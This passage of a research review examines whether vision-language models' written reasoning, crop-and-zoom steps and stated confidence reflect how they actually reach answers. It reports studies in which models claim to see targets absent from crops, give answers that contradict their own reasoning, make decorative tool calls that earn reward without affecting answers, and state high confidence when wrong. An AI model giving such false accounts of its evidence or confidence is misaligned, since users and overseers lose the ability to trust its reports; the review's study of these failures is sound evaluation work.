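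Accuracy rose for three of the four models when their descriptions were corrected. On another benchmark, HallusionBench, ThinkLite-VL went from 55.3% to 64.3%. This is some evidence that the descriptions influence the answers, but it isn't clean, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a stronger model and its flags give the smaller model information about where it went wrong. With a different checker, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ThinkLite-VL's false descriptions on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, while its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. The drop in accuracy amounts to nine questions and could be chance, but the answers did not improve even though the descriptions had far fewer errors.

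### Training that rewards only the answer

Uppaal and colleagues checked whether the written descriptions matched the image. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, checked whether the answer matched the written reasoning. They call such a match "faithfulness" but make clear that it means only consistency and doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

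The team, mostly at Apple, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The questions were mainly about counting and spatial relations. A response received the full reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format, and 0.1 for the format alone. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning led to the answer. Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

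Rewarding a right answer only when the reasoning agreed with it kept the two consistent. But when the researchers combined this reward with training on both helpful and misleading captions, the model tended to learn the shortcut of following helpful captions instead of checking them against the image.

Zhao and colleagues also planted false reasoning in five existing models. For a picture of a lamp above a table, they began the model's reasoning with the statement that the lamp was not above the table, then let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, but some models still gave many right answers. In many of these cases, the answer differed from the conclusion of the reasoning. The models that best resisted the false text were also the least consistent, even without planted text. A model that ignores bad reasoning is more likely to answer correctly, but its users can't rely on the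 reasoning to learn where the answer came from.

Four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent and harder to mislead. But reasoning that agrees perfectly with the answer can still misdescribe the image. Given a misleading caption about a bucket, one closed model reinterpreted a cooler in the picture as a "bucket".

The same study contains a visual version of the truncation test. The researchers replaced the reasoning of the five existing models with an empty stub and compared accuracy on five benchmarks. Removing the reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of the 25 comparisons and raised it by more than 5 points in the other two.

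The models' internal certainty changed much more. Zhao and colleagues measured entropy, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one output. On the benchmark CV-Bench, VLAA-Thinker's entropy was 0.019 with reasoning and 1.14 without, while its accuracy was nearly the same (77.0% with reasoning and 77.5% without). With reasoning, the model was almost certain of its answers, even though 23% of them were wrong. This is probably because choosing the matching option is easy once the model has written a conclusion. The probability of that option would then measure how clearly the text points to it, and would be a poor measure of how well the image supports it.

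Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that prompting a model to write out a chain of thought obscured the signals researchers use to detect hallucinations, meaning content that the model makes up. For example, a detector that measures uncertainty in the model's probabilities can miss a mistake, because writing out confident reasoning can reduce that uncertainty even when the answer is still wrong.

### What carries over to crops

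A crop comes straight from the photograph, so the model can't add a dog that isn't there, as it could in a written description. This is an advantage over written reasoning, but the model still decides where to crop, what to write about the result and what to answer, and each of these can be unfaithful.

Suppose the street has two parking signs, one for each side, and the user writes "I think it's 8 PM". The remark may lead the model to crop the sign that reads 8 PM, although the user has parked on the other side. The crop is real and the reading is correct, but the trace doesn't show why the model chose that sign. Checking the crop wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missing evidence lies outside it.

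A crop makes a misreading easier to catch, provided that the product shows the crop and the user can interpret it. The user sees the picture beside the claim about it, instead of having to find the relevant spot in the photograph before checking a text description.

Researchers can't see the crop's influence on the answer either way, but they can test it directly by swapping the crop for a different picture, much as Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into written reasoning. METR's point about necessity helps predict the result. If the digits are 7 pixels high and illegible in the reduced photograph, silent computation can't recover them, so a model that reads many unpredictable signs correctly must be using its crops. If the digits are already legible in the reduced photograph, the model can read them without the crop.

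## Whether crops and zooms affect the answer

If a crop matters to an answer, replacing it with a picture of something else should change the answer at least sometimes. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of swap on six open models that crop and zoom. They started from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means changing the first can change the second.

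The graph has three routes from the photograph and question to the answer. On the direct route, the model answers from its first look. On the picture route, the model requests a crop, and what the crop shows affects the answer. On the request route, asking for a crop affects the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that has just written "let me zoom in to confirm 6 PM" may be more likely to answer 6 PM even if the crop shows only a hedge.

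### Turning the tool off and returning wrong crops

Wang and colleagues first ran each model with and without its crop tool. They then made the tool always return the wrong crop, a piece of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. The models could react to the wrong crop, for example by trying again, for up to 12 calls. The table gives accuracy on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs.

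| Model | No tool | Tool on | Tool on, wrong crops | Runs that hit the call limit with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes's crops had no measurable effect on its accuracy. It did as well without the tool as with it, and just as well when it received wrong crops instead of the ones it requested. Its accuracy rose slightly with wrong crops, but one question is worth about half a percentage point, so the rise is too small to be meaningful.

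Thyme's row looks similar, but it is weak evidence of how Thyme uses crops, because the model called the tool only about once every ten questions. It still scored three points higher with the tool on, and it kept two of those points when given the wrong crops. The runs with and without the tool also used different instructions, so a gain from turning the tool on may not come from the crops.

Accuracy collapsed for Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models. Their reasoning often included statements that the returned picture didn't match the request, and they made more crop calls until they had none left. A run that ended without an answer counted as wrong, so these drops reflect both lost evidence and missing answers.

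Cropping can also help more on some questions than others. On VisualProbe, a harder set of visual searches, turning the tool on raised Mini-o3's score from 33.7% to 55.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 36.9% to 48.6%, while DeepEyes stayed at 42.9%. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.7 points lower with the tool.

DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. It wrote that the glove looked like rubber and added, "Let's zoom in on the glove to confirm its material." In this run, the zoom tool returned random coloured pixels. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber". The answer was probably right, since the glove is visible in the original photograph, but the zoom provided no evidence for it.

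### Replacing one crop at a time

Corrupting every crop changes the whole run, including how many calls the model makes. To isolate the effect of one crop, Wang and colleagues stopped the model just after the crop came back, added the marker that opens an answer, and read the probabilities of the option letters to see which answer the model favoured. The margin is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, so it runs from −1 to 1.

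They took the margin before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop from elsewhere in the photograph, with the preceding text and the request unchanged. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the rise after the real crop minus the rise after the random one:

VEG = (margin after real crop − margin before) − (margin after random crop − margin before)

The parking sign example can be worked through with invented numbers. Before the crop, the model gives 6 PM a probability of 0.60 and 8 PM 0.30, a margin of 0.30. After a crop of the sign, these become 0.90 and 0.05, so the margin rises by 0.55. After a crop of a hedge, they become 0.70 and 0.20, so the margin rises by 0.20. The VEG is the difference between these two increases, 0.35. The remaining 0.20 would have appeared whether the tool returned the sign or the hedge, so it can't be attributed to the sign.

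These are the averages on V\* for the three models that the paper examined most closely:

| Model | Rise after real crop | Rise after random crop | VEG | Calls with almost no VEG | Calls made with the margin already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

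For DeepEyes, the rise after a random crop was 0.359, about 87% of the 0.412 rise after a real one, so most of the rise came from making the call. The share was about 45% for Mini-o3 and less than 1% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The average hides large differences between calls. Over half of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls had almost no effect, mainly because the margin for the right answer was already high and had little room to rise. When the margin was 0.95 or lower, the average VEG was 0.55, which is very large on this scale. Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a run went on, with average VEG falling from 0.104 for the first crop to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 after that.

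A crop can also make the answer worse. In runs where Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrong, its average VEG was −0.20, so the real crops had pushed it away from the correct option more than random crops would have. This model uses its crops, including those it misreads or takes from the wrong place.

The margin is calculated from the probabilities of the option letters and requires an answer key. Users never see it, and it can change independently of the confidence a model states. DeepEyes might state 90% before and after a crop while its margin rises by 0.4, or its stated confidence might change while the margin stays the same. Still, the result shows that a model's preference for an answer can strengthen after a crop that contains no evidence, and it would not be surprising if stated confidence sometimes rose too.

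VEG is measured before the model has written anything about the crop. If a model needs to describe a picture before it can use it, VEG will miss some of the picture's influence. This probably matters little for DeepEyes, because its accuracy didn't fall when the tool returned wrong crops throughout, even though the model could write about them.

### How many runs make good use of their crops

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort each run into one of four groups. A run with no tool call is "No-call". A run is "Calling Without Looking" if the margin was above 0.95 before the first crop, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. Of the remaining runs, those that kept cropping after the margin had passed 0.95, or that hit the call limit, are "Looking Without Planning". The paper labels the rest "Calibrated", but this has nothing to do with the calibration of stated confidence,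 so "effective use" is a clearer name. The shares on V\* are:

| Model | Effective use | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | No call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 45.0% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| DeepEyes | 7.9% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of "calling without looking", but for different reasons. The paper's counts of first calls imply that Qwen3-VL-8B was close to certain of the right answer before its first crop in about 65% of all runs, and that in another 5% or so, a crop could have helped but none did. For DeepEyes, the figures are about 29% and 44%.

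The label "calling without looking" is also too harsh for some runs. The rule counts only crops that *raise* the margin, so a run in which every crop lowered it gets the same label, even though those crops clearly had an effect. Such runs probably account for part of Qwen3-VL-8B's remaining 5%.

Most of the accuracy gained from the tool came from the effective runs. In this group, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 36.2 percentage points more often than on the same questions without tools. This added 7.6 points to its overall score, slightly more than its total gain of 6.9, because accuracy fell slightly in the other groups. Mini-o3 got 3.3 of its 5.5 points from effective runs. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a run only counts as effective if a crop moved the model toward the correct answer. The shares of runs in each group are more informative, and they were similar on HR-Bench 4K,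 a set of questions about very large images, where effective runs made up 4.9% for DeepEyes, 10.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 42.8% for Mini-o3.

The reasoning text gives some independent support for the grouping. The model had written its final answer before the first crop in about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of the effective runs.

### Reports of targets that aren't there

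A model might describe a crop accurately but ignore it when answering. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tested the descriptions by keeping each run on V\* up to the first crop and then replacing the returned picture with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop that didn't contain it. A judge model decided whether the next piece of reasoning described the target as visible. The test covered DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner, CodeV (a model that crops by writing code) and FaithTWI, the paper's own model.

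DeepEyes answered that the target was present in 98.8% of cases where it was absent, while CodeV answered that it was absent in 87.9% of cases where it was visible. The table shows the likelihood ratio for the sentence "I see it", calculated from these rates. Its last two columns apply Bayes' rule, starting from a 50% chance that the crop contains the target.

| Model | Reports the target when present | Reports the target when absent | Likelihood ratio of "I see it" | Chance the target is there after "I see it" | Chance after "I don't see it" |
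|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 17 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| FaithTWI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 42 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

When DeepEyes reports seeing the target in a crop, that is no evidence that the target is there. The same report from CodeV is good evidence, but it is rare, and CodeV's much more common reports of not seeing the target are almost no evidence that it is absent. Pixel-Reasoner's reports of not seeing the target are credible, but its reports of seeing it mostly aren't. A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. On equal numbers of crops with and without the target, CodeV's reports are right 55.2% of the time and DeepEyes's 50.0%, which makes the two models look about equally bad.

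CodeV's ratio of 17 is rough, because the 0.7% false-alarm rate comes from very few replies. The ratio also depends on the kind of wrong image used. Pixel-Reasoner reported seeing a target that wasn't there in 56.9% of random crops but in about 95% of plain grey or black images, which is odd because a black image should be the easiest case.

Reports about the models' own crops were less reliable. Among crops that CodeV had chosen itself, it reported the target in 15.9% of those that showed it and 10.7% of those that missed it. The likelihood ratio falls from 17 to about 1.5, so when CodeV reports the target, the chance that the crop shows it falls from 0.95 to 0.60. For FaithTWI this chance falls from 0.98 to 0.84, although only 22 of its own crops missed the target. When a model's own crop misses, it probably often shows a lookalike, which is easier to mistake for the target than a random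 piece of the photograph.

These are the chances that the target is in the crop. The answer can be right whether or not it is, because the model still has the original photograph as input. When DeepEyes writes that the crop shows a green cart, it may well be describing a cart it saw in the full photograph. In that case it describes the photograph correctly but is wrong about what the crop shows.

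Four people checked a sample of the replies and agreed with the judge model on 95.6% of those with replaced pictures. They also recorded what each model did after a crop missed the target. DeepEyes continued as if the target were there in 90.9% of cases, while FaithTWI zoomed again in 92.4%. CodeV zoomed again in 76.2%, but it often does this when the target is clearly visible, so zooming again doesn't show that it detected a problem with the first crop.

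### Right answers from crops that missed the evidence

Researchers can also test whether a crop could have supported the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, showed GPT-4o only the crops from a run and asked it to answer the question. On V\*, DeepEyes's crops were sufficient in 59.4% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner's in 41.0%, although both models answered almost 90% of the same questions correctly. On HR-Bench 8K, which has even larger images, DeepEyes was right in 70.8% of cases, but its crops were sufficient in only 25.8%.

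Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, used a looser test, checking whether any crop showed an object from the question. Among correct answers on V\*, 57% of DeepEyes's, 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's and roughly 80% of CodeV's passed. On HR-Bench 8K, only 6.7% of DeepEyes's runs had both a right answer and a crop that showed the target. That is hard to reconcile with the 25.8% from Liu and colleagues, even considering that they didn't require a right answer. Both groups used GPT-4o as the judge, so the exact shares seem to depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions and on details of the runs.

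*Beyond Accuracy* does not need a judge. Its benchmark, ViEBench, has 200 large photographs in which experts drew a box around the smallest region that contains the evidence. On average, these boxes cover less than 1% of the photograph. A crop counts as a hit if it contains more than half of the box, or if more than half of the crop lies inside the box. This rule is generous, because a crop of the entire photograph would pass. The figures below are for the 100 questions that test perception alone.

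| Model | Right, with a crop on the evidence | Right, without one | Wrong, with a crop on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 41% | 38% | 3% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 54% | 24% | 12% |
| Mini-o3 | 65% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62% | 11% | 7% |

DeepEyes gave nearly half of its right answers without cropping the evidence, compared with about one in eight for Qwen3-VL-8B. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B did no better than the 8B model, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. On the other 100 questions, which also require background knowledge and several steps of reasoning, Mini-o3 cropped the evidence well but still answered wrongly in 28% of cases.

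A crop that misses the target is stronger evidence about whether the model used it than a crop that shows the target. A model can't have read the hour from a crop that leaves out the parking sign, but it may still have ignored a crop that includes the sign, and we can only find out by swapping in a different picture. Most of CodeV's right answers come with a crop of the target, but when Hou and colleagues masked, scrambled, replaced or removed the returned pictures, only 8.0% to 9.6% of its final answers changed. Its reasoning text changed in 79% to 90% of cases, so the model often reasoned differently after a bad picture but still gave the same answer.

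Liu and colleagues compared the effect of corrupting the crops with that of corrupting the text. They replaced the crops with pieces from the wrong place, or had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Mistake in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\* | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
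| Pixel-Reasoner, V\* | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All four text effects were statistically significant and none of the crop effects was. But the replay test alone isn't enough to conclude that the answers depend on the text rather than the crops, because the text stayed the same when the crops changed. If a model had read the real crop and written "the digit is a 6", that sentence could still carry the crop's content to the answer after the crop was gone. Wang and colleagues rejected this kind of replay for that reason and let their models write new text in response to the wrong crops. DeepEyes's accuracy didn't fall in their version either, so the conclusion holds for DeepEyes.

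### Whether a decorative crop is harmless confirmation

A defender of these models could say that many "decorative" crops are double-checks. Someone who has already read a sign may glance at it again before parking, and we wouldn't call the second glance dishonest just because it didn't change their mind. On this view, we should expect a VEG of zero when the model was already right.

The objection is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was nearly certain of the right answer before most of its first crops. Yet its behavior changed when the crops were wrong. The average number of calls per question rose from 1.1 to 6.5, and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because the model ran out of calls without answering. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy with wrong crops rose to 73.0%.

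That is 11 points below the 84.2% that the model scored with no tool. Losing the benefit of good crops should have lowered its score only to about 84%. The further drop suggests that wrong crops misled the model, or that a long series of failed attempts confused it. Mini-o3's score fell much further, from 82.3% with no tool to 36.6% with a forced answer. With black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% even without a forced answer, partly because it sometimes treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the original photograph. With random coloured pixels, it scored only 28.8%, about the same as with wrong crops.

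So if a user can see the whole trace, a single confirming crop from Qwen3-VL-8B is some evidence that the model looked in the right place. If the crop had shown the wrong place, the trace would often have included several more attempts. The crop's content can affect what the model does next even when it doesn't affect the answer.

This defence doesn't apply to DeepEyes. It made one tool call per question whether the crops were right or wrong, and Hou and colleagues found that corrupting its pictures changed its later tool calls in at most 0.5% of cases. A crop doesn't check an answer if the outcome would have been the same whatever the crop showed, even when the answer is right.

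### How training can produce decorative steps

Four of the five research groups suspect that the cause is how these models are trained. The models' reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question and favours those with above-average rewards. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a right answer earns the same reward whether or not the model relied on the crop.

Suppose a model tries the parking question eight times and gets six right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. Subtracting that average from each reward gives right attempts a score of +0.25 and wrong ones −0.75. In the training that Hou and colleagues describe, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score. If one of the six right attempts includes the sentence "I can see the sign in the crop" when the crop shows a hedge, training reinforces that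 false sentence along with the answer. If all eight attempts are right, they all score zero, and the attempts that read the crop correctly get no advantage over those that didn't.

This matters most when the training questions are easy enough to answer without zooming. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. The model's accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so much of what it learned was to answer better without zooming. The tool added only 2.2 points to the finished model's accuracy. Over the same training, the rate at which the model denied seeing a target that was in the crop fell from 24.6% to 0%, and the rate at which it reported seeing one that was absent rose from 51.7% to 100%. At the start, the model was about 1.5 times as likely to write "I see it" when the target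 was in the crop as when it was absent. By the end, it wrote this after every crop, so the ratio was exactly 1.

The questions in DeepEyes's training set seem to need little zooming. In the same paper, another model was trained on these questions with a bonus for answering correctly without the zoom tool. By the thirteenth training step, it used the tool in fewer than 1% of attempts. It still scored 85.5% on V\*.

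If crops are often unnecessary, a model rewarded only for correct answers might be expected to stop making them. Hou and colleagues saw this in their own runs, where rewarding accuracy alone eventually led to text-only reasoning. They argue, as do Liu and colleagues, that decorative crops persist because some training schemes also reward tool use, whatever the tool returns. The model can earn that reward with any crop and get the answer some other way.

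Liu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of this. They trained the same starting model under different rewards and measured how often its crops on V\* were sufficient to answer the question. The share was 28.8% when they rewarded accuracy and correct formatting, 7.9% when they also encouraged cropping, and 75.9% when they rewarded crops for being sufficient and small. The reward clearly affects what the crops contain. But this comparison doesn't show whether the models used the crops, and CodeV is a reason not to assume they did. It was rewarded for cropping the right place, yet it still answered that most of the targets it was shown were absent.

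There is also evidence that an answer-only reward isn't enough to cause the problem. One variant of FaithTWI was first trained on 1,000 worked examples of how to respond to a crop, including crops that miss the target. It was then rewarded only for right answers and correct formatting, and it reported targets that weren't there in only 7.4% of random crops. Another variant was trained without those examples but kept the careful choice of questions and the bonus for tool-free answers, and its rate was 96.3%. Both variants also trained on harder questions than DeepEyes did, some of them unanswerable, so these results don't isolate the effect of the examples. Still, the model's behavior before reinforcement learning seems to matter at least as much as the reward.

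Wang and colleagues call their version of the reward explanation a hypothesis. To test it properly, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the reward and then swap the crops. The finding that some models ignore their crops doesn't depend on the result.

### Closed models

All the models in these swap tests are open, and most have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They are far less capable than the closed models behind most commercial products, and they differ widely from one another, so we can't safely assume that a current frontier model behaves like DeepEyes. *Beyond Accuracy* includes OpenAI's o3, but only among the models without tools, where it scored 71% on perception questions. Wang and colleagues leave the question of closed models open, noting that o3 and o4-mini provide neither the token probabilities that VEG requires nor a way to change the returned images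 during a run.

The second obstacle doesn't apply when a developer supplies the crop tool, because the developer's software then controls which picture goes back to the model. The developer could return a piece of hedge instead of the parking sign and record whether the model still answers "6 PM, 90% sure". VEG would still be unavailable, but this simpler test needs no access to the model's internals and would cover the stated confidence as well as the answer.

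## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy and depends on what was seen

OpenAI's o3 can crop and zoom while it reasons, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy unusually well. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. These are some of the results on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions about images from many academic subjects, each with ten options:

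| Model | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.109 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.66 |

o3 and o1 have similar accuracy, but o3's calibration error is about a fifth of o1's. If o1 was overconfident in every confidence band, it stated about 95% on average and was right 70% of the time. o3's average confidence was within 5 points of its accuracy. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

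Xuan and colleagues offer the best case so far that looking again makes a model's confidence more honest. They class o3 and o4-mini as models that reason with images, and they conclude that this kind of reasoning improves calibration.

### Whether image tools explain o3's calibration

o3 and o1 are different models, so their training could explain the gap as easily as cropping could. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't analyse the cause, because OpenAI hasn't published how the models work. Their description of the set-up doesn't say whether o3 had its image tools switched on, or how often it used them. The 0.047 might come from runs without a single crop.

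o4-mini also counts against the explanation. It has the same image tools as o3, yet its error of 0.174 is nearer to o1's than to o3's. GPT-5, which is newer and more accurate than o3, has about twice o3's error.

Other results in the same paper suggest that o3 is more cautious in general. On maths problems given as formulas, without images, o3 was right 99.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.075. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, and o3's average confidence must have been 92% or 93%. o1 was right just as often, but its average confidence was at least 98%. The same caution probably explains some of o3's advantage on hard visual questions. It can't explain all of it, because lowering every confidence score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, and o3's AUROC was also higher.

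o3's advantage was larger for pictures than for text. IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same problems in both forms, makes this easy to see. o1's ECE was 0.109 with text and 0.265 with pictures, while o3's was 0.081 with text and 0.037 with pictures. Image tools could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of always stating about 95%. o1's accuracy was 87% with text and only 69% with pictures, and a model that keeps stating the same high number looks worse calibrated whenever the questions get harder.

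Xuan and colleagues also tested the same model with and without an added visual step, although the step was a written description instead of a crop. They asked the model to describe the picture and say how confident it was in the description, and then to solve the problem with that in mind. On IsoBench pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, which probably explains about half of the drop, since an overconfident model's ECE falls by 0.033 if it gets 3.3 more answers right per hundred and states the same confidence as before. Asking for the confidence in a separate prompt, with no description, lowered ECE to 0.402.

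The ECE of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.467 to 0.424 with the description. It rose to 0.455 when the researchers asked the model to refine the description and update its confidence before answering.

### An experiment that would settle it

A clean test would ask one model the same questions three times, with the same wording each time to ask for its confidence. The model would answer once without its crop tool, once with it, and once with a tool that returns crops from the wrong place. A developer who supplies the crop tool could run all three versions, even on a commercial model.

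Comparing expected calibration error (ECE) with and without the crop tool would not show whether a model's confidence depends on what it saw. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the tool. If it had stated 90% for every answer in both conditions, its ECE would have fallen from 0.077 to 0.022, and it would have looked much more honest even though its stated confidence never changed. The run with wrong crops would reveal this, because Mini-o3's accuracy there fell to 36.6% even when the researchers forced an answer. A model that still stated 90% in that run would clearly not be basing its confidence on its crops.

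The most informative result would be how much a wrong crop changes the model's confidence on each question. Confidence should drop sharply if the model needs the right crop to read the answer, but a small drop is fine if it doesn't.

We know of no published version of this experiment, though one may exist. Tests on text-only tools and on damaged images are similar to parts of it.

### Search tools, code tools and wrong answers

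In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tool in a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model could search for facts to answer general knowledge questions, or run Python code to solve maths problems. For each tool, they tested the model without it, with a prompt that explained how to use it, and after reinforcement learning in using it. They then averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

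| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | With a prompt | After training | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 19.8% |
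| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Both differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Since the comparison included only wrong answers, the increase in confidence with search was unjustified.

Xuan and colleagues think feedback explains the difference. When code fails, the model receives an error message showing that something went wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, often with the same words as the question, and the model may become more confident just because it searched.

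This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The kind of tool and the kind of question changed together, and the study has no condition in which the model searched for help with maths. In the last condition, the model had also been through reinforcement learning, which can change its confidence whether or not it uses a tool. The changes after prompting alone don't have this second problem and are in the same direction, though they are smaller for search.

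The model was also badly overconfident when it used code, stating 87% to 89% confidence in its wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the model trained to use code had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.692, almost the same as the 0.699 on HotpotQA for the model trained to use search. Its ECE was 0.151 on the easier MATH-500 problems, mostly because it got more of them right.

A crop tool resembles both code execution and web search. Like code, it returns the same output for the same input, and it doesn't bring in other people's mistakes as a web search can. But like a web search, it doesn't signal the model's mistakes. It returns a picture for any valid coordinates, with no error message if the model has cropped the wrong sign. If a lack of negative feedback causes overconfidence, crops should cause it too. DeepEyes reports the target in almost every crop, which fits this prediction, although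 its stated confidence might behave differently.

### Confidence when the picture gets worse

Damaging an image is a simple way to test whether a model's confidence depends on the image. If noise hides the evidence and accuracy falls, confidence should fall too. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the important parts of images. Accuracy dropped steeply, but average confidence barely changed.

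The paper calculates a "confidence" score from the model's token probabilities and does not ask the model to state its confidence. In the paper's examples, the score runs from about 15 to 17. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual maths problems, it fell by 0.32 with added noise and by 0.24 with part of the image covered. It rose by about 0.1 when the image was pixelated or the viewpoint changed. These small changes are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because it solved only about 23% of such problems with clean images, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The calibration error, which was already 0.65, grew by less than 0.02.

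Du and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of clean and noisy images, rewarding it when its confidence score was higher for the clean one. After training, damaging the image lowered the score by between 0.86 and 1.39, several times more than before. But calibration error on clean images improved only from 0.65 to 0.62. A model can therefore become much more sensitive to image damage and remain almost as overconfident.

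A model's stated confidence can barely change even when the image is badly degraded. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food, asking them to choose the dish from four options. The models saw each photograph clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels each. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. It was still 87% for the darkest photographs, where the model was right only 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

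On clean photographs the same model was right 99% of the time, so always stating about 90% confidence gave it a respectable ECE of 0.09. Its confidence looked well calibrated but couldn't help anyone find the errors. The calibration looked bad only when the photographs became too dark to read.

The model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. With strong glare, Qwen2-VL-2B made 13 errors, and the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for the average probability of the answer tokens. After severe shrinking and re-enlarging, which is close to what happens to a distant sign, stated confidence scored 0.50 and token probability 0.95. Ferdous concludes that the model contains information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

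The pattern is consistent, but the evidence is weaker than the AUROC figures suggest. In three of the four conditions where the paper calls the difference statistically robust, the model made only one error, so the AUROC depends entirely on how that one wrong answer ranked against the correct ones. The second model, SmolVLM, stated a usable confidence in only one of five trial attempts, so Ferdous could measure only its token probabilities, which were a weaker guide. Qwen2-VL-2B's constant stated confidence of 90% may come partly from the examples in the prompt.

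Token probabilities are not a safe replacement either. They hardly fell in the darkest photographs, where their AUROC was 0.62. They can also stop being meaningful when a model reasons at length, as they did with VLAA-Thinker. The models in Ferdous's test gave short answers, so their probabilities were more closely related to the picture.

### How VL-Calibration works

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to write a description of the image, then their reasoning and an answer. The model also states two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

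overall = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

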